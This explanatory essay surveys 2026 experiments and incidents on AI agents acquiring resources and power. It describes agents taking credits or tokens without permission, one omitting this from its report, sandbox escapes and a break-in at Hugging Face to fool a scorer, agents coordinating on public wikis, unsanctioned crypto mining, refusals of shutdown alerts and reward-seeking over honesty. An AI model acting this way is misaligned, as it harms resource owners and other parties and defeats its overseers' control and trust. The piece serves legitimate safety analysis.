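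When the prompt included the discouraging text, larger models trained as assistants showed less of the behaviour than smaller ones. This fits the idea that capable models stay in character more reliably, and counts against the idea that ability itself makes models acquisitive. The result is only partly reassuring, because attackers can write prompts too. The paper describes a dilemma in which developers need models that are easy to steer, but this also helps people who want to steer them towards harm. The problem is worst for models with public weights, which anybody can retrain.

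### A simulated world with scarce food

*Sugarscape*, a simulation from the 1990s, placed simple agents on a grid where they had to find sugar to survive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models in a similar world. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and reproducing used 150. An agent died when its energy reached zero. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told what was around them and what actions they could take, but were not told to survive.

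Agents shared food and reproduced when food was plentiful. When it was extremely scarce, some models attacked other agents for it, in the worst cases more than 80% of the time. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. Obedience fell from 100% without the poison to 33% with it.

An agent needs to be alive to fetch treasure, so some of this behavior could be instrumental reasoning. But the agents also gathered food when they had no task that food would help with. Imitation explains this more simply, because a world with energy, food and death closely resembles a survival game, and characters in survival games try to live. The experiment shows that a model can behave as if it valued survival without being given that goal, but not whether it would do so in an office, where nothing suggests a struggle for food.

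### Office work with a tempting shortcut

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. A language model judge looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as adding a secret way to log in or diverting computing time.

The judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those judgments. After correction for such errors, six of the models sought power in at most 1.5% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.6%. Resource acquisition, which was scored separately and not corrected, averaged 0.87% and was highest in GPT-5 mini, at 3.7%. Azarm and colleagues also tested the judge on 40 trials with explicit instructions to seek power, and it flagged every one. Because these cases were blatant, the result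 is only weak evidence that the judge can recognise subtle power-seeking.

Some of the behaviour looked more like confusion than ambition. Gemini 2.5 Pro would finish a task, see the next one's name in the list, guess what it involved and start work. Persistence mattered too, as models sought power 8.7% of the time when they needed 16 to 20 turns for a task, compared with 1.0% when they needed five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast never sought power, partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

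Two of the conditions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. With the threat alone, the average rate before correction was 1%, compared with 2% with no threat. Claude Opus 4.6 did often go back and repair earlier tasks to stay above 70%, and it openly said that was why. It is hard to call this a survival instinct, because the prompt also asked the model to pass more tests.

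*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a test with better controls, which helps to separate reasons from habits. Ten models did seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can ask for an extension or move credits from another team without the required approval. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 attempts in total, and a program checked the resulting files to see whether the model had used the shortcut.

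The models took shortcuts in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The published differences between conditions imply these numbers for each:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical and existence is at stake | 3 | 1.4% |
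| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The models almost never took a permitted shortcut that didn't help, and they took forbidden ones most often when nothing else would finish the task. This pattern fits instrumental reasoning better than a habit of acquiring credits, which should have led the models to take them even when they weren't useful. The instrumental reasoning seems weak, though, because the models usually didn't take the shortcut even when it was both useful and permitted.

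Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official procedure in the budget task left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. Both models had the same reason to take the credits, so intelligence and a goal weren't enough to determine what they did.

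Modest changes to the instructions had a large effect. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to four, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem. The samples were small, and the models in both studies are older than the strongest systems of late 2026. The tasks were also short, so the models had little time to benefit from anything they acquired.

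### What such tests can miss

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may play the role it thinks the test calls for. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' visible reasoning and found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of 1,680 attempts, and in ten of those the model didn't take the shortcut. The search couldn't detect awareness the models didn't express. In training runs of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled attempts, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

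Models can also appear to resist when their instructions are unclear. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent a security alert, with a code the models had received earlier, telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60–70% of the time, arguing that the alert was a trick because it had arrived as an ordinary user's message. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message. Azarm and colleagues sensibly excluded these refusals from their power-seeking scores. Any refusal to stop is a problem for a model's operators, but a refusal because the alert looks fake needs a different remedy from a refusal to avoid being shut down.

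What a model says about its wishes may not match what it does. *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares the part of a current AI system that talks to users and apologises to them with Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, the German ambassador to Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. Yudkowsky thinks that this part is similarly not in charge of the part that writes code. He bases this on his own use of the models, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. If he is right, a model might ask for freedom but do nothing to get it, or disclaim any interest in power and still take another team's credits.

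### Learning to please the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems. It tests whether reinforcement learning teaches a model reward-seeking, the paper's term for doing what the grader rewards even when users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking is normally invisible, because a model that aims to help and a model that aims for a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

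Simply telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because the model may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what it believed:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, that described what a grader rewards and what somebody else prefers. In one set, the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another.
2. They wrote a second set with the preferences swapped.
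3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same ordinary tasks.
4. They measured how much more often the copies used a style when the grader was the one who favoured it.

The swap matters because a model might assume that users want whatever the grader wants. When the two disagree, the model has to side with one of them. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party, such as the user. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

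They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is better evidence about reinforcement learning than a comparison of o1 with unrelated models, because the o3 versions differed mainly in how much training they had received.

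Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended largely on what it thought would score well. Both sets of documents made the early version much more honest than before, so the differences between the honesty rates are more informative than the rates themselves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a log.

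Seeking a high score isn't the same as seeking resources. But a model whose final goal was its grader's approval would have instrumental reasons to look for the answers to tests, or even to take control of the grader, much as Omohundro's chess robot might change its count of wins. A model might also want approval only as a means, for example to avoid being retrained, and the method doesn't distinguish these cases. The results come from one run without safety training, so they show what this kind of pressure can do, but they don't show how the released o3 behaved.

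### Why a strategy that works everywhere resembles a drive

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every training environment. A simple calculation shows why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, 100 at each of ten kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the model uses in 10% of its attempts at that kind. The model also uses a general strategy, studying the grader, in 1% of its attempts at every kind. The tricks and the general strategy all earn a high score whenever the model uses them.

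Each trick then gets 100 × 10% = 10 rewards, and the general strategy gets 1,000 × 1% = 10. With the same 1,000 attempts spread over 1,000 kinds of task, each trick gets an average of 0.1 rewards, while the general strategy still gets 10. If the model initially tried the general strategy only 0.1% of the time, the strategy would need 100 kinds of task, instead of ten, to earn as many rewards as each trick. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a more detailed toy model, where reward-seeking wins out if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

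Teun van der Weij and colleagues give this idea stronger support in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They present a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which they checked against real training runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Around a million environments are now in use, so this pressure could be strong. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks at random among the goals that fit, but this framework gives a reason why training would favour some of them.

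A model tends to use a narrow trick only in the kind of task where it works, but it may carry a general strategy into tasks it has never seen, including some where the strategy doesn't help. From the outside, this looks like a drive in Omohundro's sense, a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it. But Omohundro's robot seeks resources for a different reason: it works out that they would help it win, so it should stop seeking them when they wouldn't. A trained model might look for extra permissions simply because doing so has usually worked.

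Many strategies that work across training environments are harmless. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is such a strategy and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Checking one's work is another. Acquisition would become a general strategy only if many environments contained something worth taking and their graders rewarded the results without penalising the taking. A developer who consistently penalised it could make restraint the general strategy instead.

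Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that would do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. According to Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only on the test cases, but do so somewhat incoherently. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that using it no longer teaches the model to defy them.

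### Seeking power for no good reason

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training could make models seek power without first judging whether they could get it. People who write about AI takeover usually assume an agent that seeks power because it has a realistic chance of getting it. But a model might have learned to play an ambitious character, or reinforcement learning might have strengthened habits of gaining control. Models can also be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as breaking into computers, while being poor at judging whether a break-in would help with a larger plan.

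Suppose ordinary work is worth 20 to a model, a successful takeover is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. If the chance of success is 1%, trying has an expected utility of 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility will keep working. A model with a habit of gaining control might try anyway. The takeover would almost certainly fail, but the model could shut down a hospital's computers in the attempt.

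Taylor concludes that this danger could arrive before the danger from agents that seek power rationally, because those agents would have reason to wait until they were strong enough. He recommends paying more attention to limiting what models can do. That advice is sound even if such habits are rare, because it doesn't depend on knowing a model's motives.

The experiments only partly support Taylor's premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of starting work that nobody had assigned is a mild example of a model exceeding its role for no purpose. But in the office tasks, models almost never took a shortcut that was of no use to them. His argument depends on models having a habit of gaining control that persists even when the control is useless, and none of the tests has clearly shown such a habit.

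### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if training leaves models with a tangle of odd habits, those habits would probably become disastrous as the models grow more powerful. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that their argument applies best to a system that pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can, because even a small flaw in such a system's goals could be fatal. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely and have few long-term goals.

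Carlsmith thinks the motives that matter most for safety are those that make a system reject opportunities to go rogue. Like a rule against stealing, they concern actions rather than the state of the world in a century. They could be quite unlike human scruples, as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they are fooled by some images that wouldn't confuse a person, suggesting that they see differently from us.

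GPT-5.5 behaved as Carlsmith would want when it reported the missing credits and stopped. We don't know whether it was honest, obedient or trying to please a grader. In his view, the reason matters less than whether the model would also stop in other situations where it could do serious harm. But the reason can't be ignored, because Højmark and colleagues found that the late version of o3 rarely kept its promise unless it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

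*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that pre-training models to imitate human text teaches them early on what people mean by honesty and harmlessness. Models can understand these concepts without caring about them, but understanding them makes it more likely that later training will build motives from them. Evolution did not have such concepts to build on when it shaped human motives.

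Carlsmith accepts that his reply leaves several problems unsolved. A system with even a few long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its scruples do not forbid. It might also pretend to have the right motives during training. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in a new situation. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on a system's motives could work, but he thinks trusting those motives to restrain systems smarter than humans "seems extremely dangerous".

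## What AI agents have taken without being asked

Researchers designed the office tasks to tempt models. In 2026, developers and outside investigators also described agents that took money, access, information or computing power in work that nobody had designed to tempt them. The most important questions in each case are whether the task required what the agent took and whether the agent stopped once it had enough.

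### Fees for a trading app

On 26 June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. Its assignment, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, included getting parts of the app to work on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. Putting a program on Sepolia requires a fee in test tokens, which have no cash value. The agent had no tokens, and nobody had given it permission to spend any.

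*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it checked 362 accounts until it found one with enough tokens, paid the fees from that account and finished the job. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the tokens were worthless and the phrase that unlocked the account was already public. It left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

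The app couldn't run on Sepolia until somebody paid the fees, so the tokens were useful in the way Bostrom describes. The agent could instead have told the user that it had no tokens, as GPT-5.5 did with the missing credits in the office task. It apparently took only what the fees required, which suggests that it took the tokens to run the app rather than for their own sake.

The account's owner lost nothing of value. According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI is concerned that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and take it without the owner's consent. An agent reasoning the same way might have left an account with real money alone, but only if it had judged the harm correctly.

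### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to cut the test machines off from the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code.

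In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness and hand in a secret code, or flag, as proof. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude instead that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

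The agents already had the flags. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says they found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they mistakenly believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. An agent that knew there was no such check could have handed in its flag, so information about the scorer was useful. The agents spent several more days looking for that information and for ways to fool the supposed check.

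About 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not meant to give them, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents couldn't do. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and some may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that need mattered. However, agents with hard tasks also tended to work longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

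Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little of their budget left, and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused to volunteer. OpenAI trains its models to work together using an official tool, and thinks this habit contributed to the agents cooperating without one.

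The attack slowed on 12 July. Many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and nothing the others had found at Hugging Face helped them fool the scorer. We'd expect agents that sought information as a means to an end to lose interest in it once it proved useless. But with the coordinators gone, the attack might have slowed anyway.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The agent's case closely resembles the example of a model that learns to borrow a second processor because doing so earns a high score.

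### A wiki, some databases and a set of chips

A hacking test may not show how agents ordinarily behave, because it asks for hacking. But OpenAI's agents also went beyond their instructions while doing a web research benchmark. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they exchanged thousands of messages on websites that anyone could edit. Fortune (2026) reported that they used one of these, a largely dormant German programming wiki, for about two months.

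The agents took space on someone else's site and got help from other agents. Moody (2026) adds in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that some made edits under a name that looked like an administrator's, for unknown reasons. The messages served the benchmark, and it's hard to see what else the agents could have wanted with an old wiki.

Grigera Naón also mentions a September report by the nonprofit Transluce that describes OpenAI agents trying to hack public databases and an Australian government website to get information for basic research tasks. These attempts matter because research, unlike ExploitGym, doesn't normally involve breaking into anything.

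ROME, an experimental agent from Alibaba, is the hardest case to explain as a means to an end. During training, it mined cryptocurrency on graphics chips that its developers had set aside for that training, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. The developers wrote that the unsafe behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction". ROME had learned to do jobs such as planning trips, which don't require cryptocurrency.

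ROME's mining could reflect a drive to acquire resources. It could also be imitation, because people who break into computers often use them for mining, and a model can learn about this from plenty of text. We could tell the two explanations apart more easily if we knew whether ROME looked for chips in other situations and whether it tried to use the coins.

### Convergence or a leaky sandbox

Several writers see instrumental convergence in these events. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's models used "early forms of instrumental convergence" to complete their tasks despite restrictions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, say the summer's agents worked together to acquire resources and internet access, among other things. The newsletter Transformer puts this explanation most simply, saying that the models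 hacked Hugging Face because doing so was a good way to achieve their goal.

LeCun blames the people in charge, telling Fortune that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Constantin reports that LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. A TechRadar writer likewise regretted having called such models "rogue" when they were doing what their makers had designed them to do.

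These readings have more in common than their authors suggest. Russell's coffee robot also does what people asked, and it stops anyone from switching it off so that it can finish the task. Someone who says the agent took the tokens to finish the app is describing an instrumental goal, whether or not they use the term.

LeCun is right that better containment would have prevented the break-in. But his phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" leaves out the limits on the agents' goal. OpenAI had asked them to pass a hacking test inside a closed environment, and the agents knew the attack was outside it. His description also doesn't fit the agents that gave up their own tasks to help others.

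If poor containment caused the problem, it should largely disappear when laboratories build better sandboxes. If instrumental reasoning caused it, better sandboxes would stop agents from getting out but not from trying, and more capable models would find more ways to succeed. Agents were more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. That fits the instrumental reasoning explanation, but an agent with more time is also more likely to find a shortcut by luck.

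In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, which could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. The models may still have had a drive in Omohundro's sense, because he defined a drive as something designers can counteract. But the result shows that a hard task doesn't by itself determine what an agent will take. Turner argues on turntrout that predicting dangerous behaviour from a task always requires an assumption about how the AI chooses among the available plans, and here OpenAI could change that choice without changing the task.

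### Whether the thesis predicted anything

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects to using the thesis to explain the Hugging Face attack or almost anything else. Arepo groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true. Arepo argues that people have used the term so loosely that the thesis may not have predicted anything meaningful, and suspects that no better definition would fix this. Even on the most generous interpretation, Arepo argues, the thesis does worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should.

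Arepo, who claims no expertise and calls the essay a work in progress, wants a framework better supported by evidence. Arepo worries that people in AI safety rely on the thesis without noticing, which could lead them to waste effort on unlikely scenarios or even help justify warlike and nationalistic policies.

A defender can answer that precise versions of the thesis exist. Tarsney defines four kinds of power and proves which of them a random agent would tend to choose, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares list the assumptions under which an agent takes timber from the forest. This work makes the thesis clear enough to test. It doesn't fully answer Arepo, because people who see convergence in news stories rarely check whether the assumptions hold for a language model.

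A defender can also point to fairly specific predictions. In 2013 Omohundro expected AI systems to get information by spying and breaking in, long before any system could. The poor record of armchair predictions in general matters less once there is direct evidence about this prediction.

The thesis has a worse record on self-preservation. Omohundro and Bostrom both list it, yet agents at OpenAI sacrificed their own runs for the group. Defenders could say that agents with a shared goal have reason to do this, like the weaker AI system that destroys itself so a stronger one can pursue the goal alone. That may be right, but a thesis that fits both self-preservation and self-sacrifice didn't predict either of them in this case. Arepo's complaint is strongest here.

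The rival explanation, that the models did what their makers designed them to do, has the same weakness. It would fit equally well whether an agent took the tokens or stopped and asked for some. OpenAI's designers also did not foresee the message board or the attack.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

The incidents show that AI agents sometimes take things nobody gave them, including in work unrelated to hacking. How often this happens can't be calculated from the incidents alone. By October 2026, OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour contained 19 incidents, according to Grigera Naón. The rate would be one in 1,000 if those came from 19,000 runs, but one in a million if they came from 19 million.

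The list is also incomplete in a way that's hard to correct for. OpenAI took three months to notice the spending on Sepolia, so it has probably missed other cases. On the other hand, the news doesn't cover agents that run out of tokens and ask for more instead of taking them.

Incidents are especially poor evidence of a lasting tendency to acquire things, because an agent's run normally ends when its task does. The agent with the trading app couldn't keep collecting tokens after that point, so we can't tell whether it stopped because it had enough or because its run ended.

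### Taking away the need

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving many copies of an agent the same job and changing only how much they need the thing they might take. The trading app would work well. An agent that takes tokens only to pay its fees should behave differently from one with a standing tendency to take them:

| What the experimenters change | An agent that takes only for the task | An agent with a standing tendency |
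|---|---|---|
| The agent has no tokens | May take some | May take some |
| The agent has just enough tokens | Might take a small reserve | May take some |
| The agent has far more than enough | Takes none | May take some |
| The job fails for a reason tokens can't fix | Takes none | May take some |
| The job is finished but the agent keeps running | Takes none | May take some |

The fourth version is included because training might teach an agent to take whatever it can access when it gets stuck. Such an agent would take nothing when it had plenty of tokens and the work was going well, so the other versions might not reveal this habit.

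The experimenters would also have to check what the agent believed. The agents at OpenAI had usable flags but kept going because they thought the flags wouldn't count. An agent that took extra tokens might likewise have overestimated the fees. Reading its reasoning would help, though a model doesn't always write down why it does something.

A convincing result would take many runs. If 100 agents with plenty of tokens took none, the true rate of theft could still be as high as 3%. The experimenters would need about 3,000 runs without a theft to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

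In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, which Moody also describes, AI agents created fake human identities to manipulate people. Experimenters could also replay this incident with a version of the test that the agents could finish without anyone's help. If the agents still created the identities, needing help couldn't be the reason.

The evidence so far suggests that agents take things because doing so helps with their task. In the office experiments, models hardly ever used a permitted shortcut unless it was useful, and the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym also support this explanation. But the result would be harder to interpret for an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Experimenters could never give that agent enough, so it would keep taking tokens of any value even if it wanted them only for its task.
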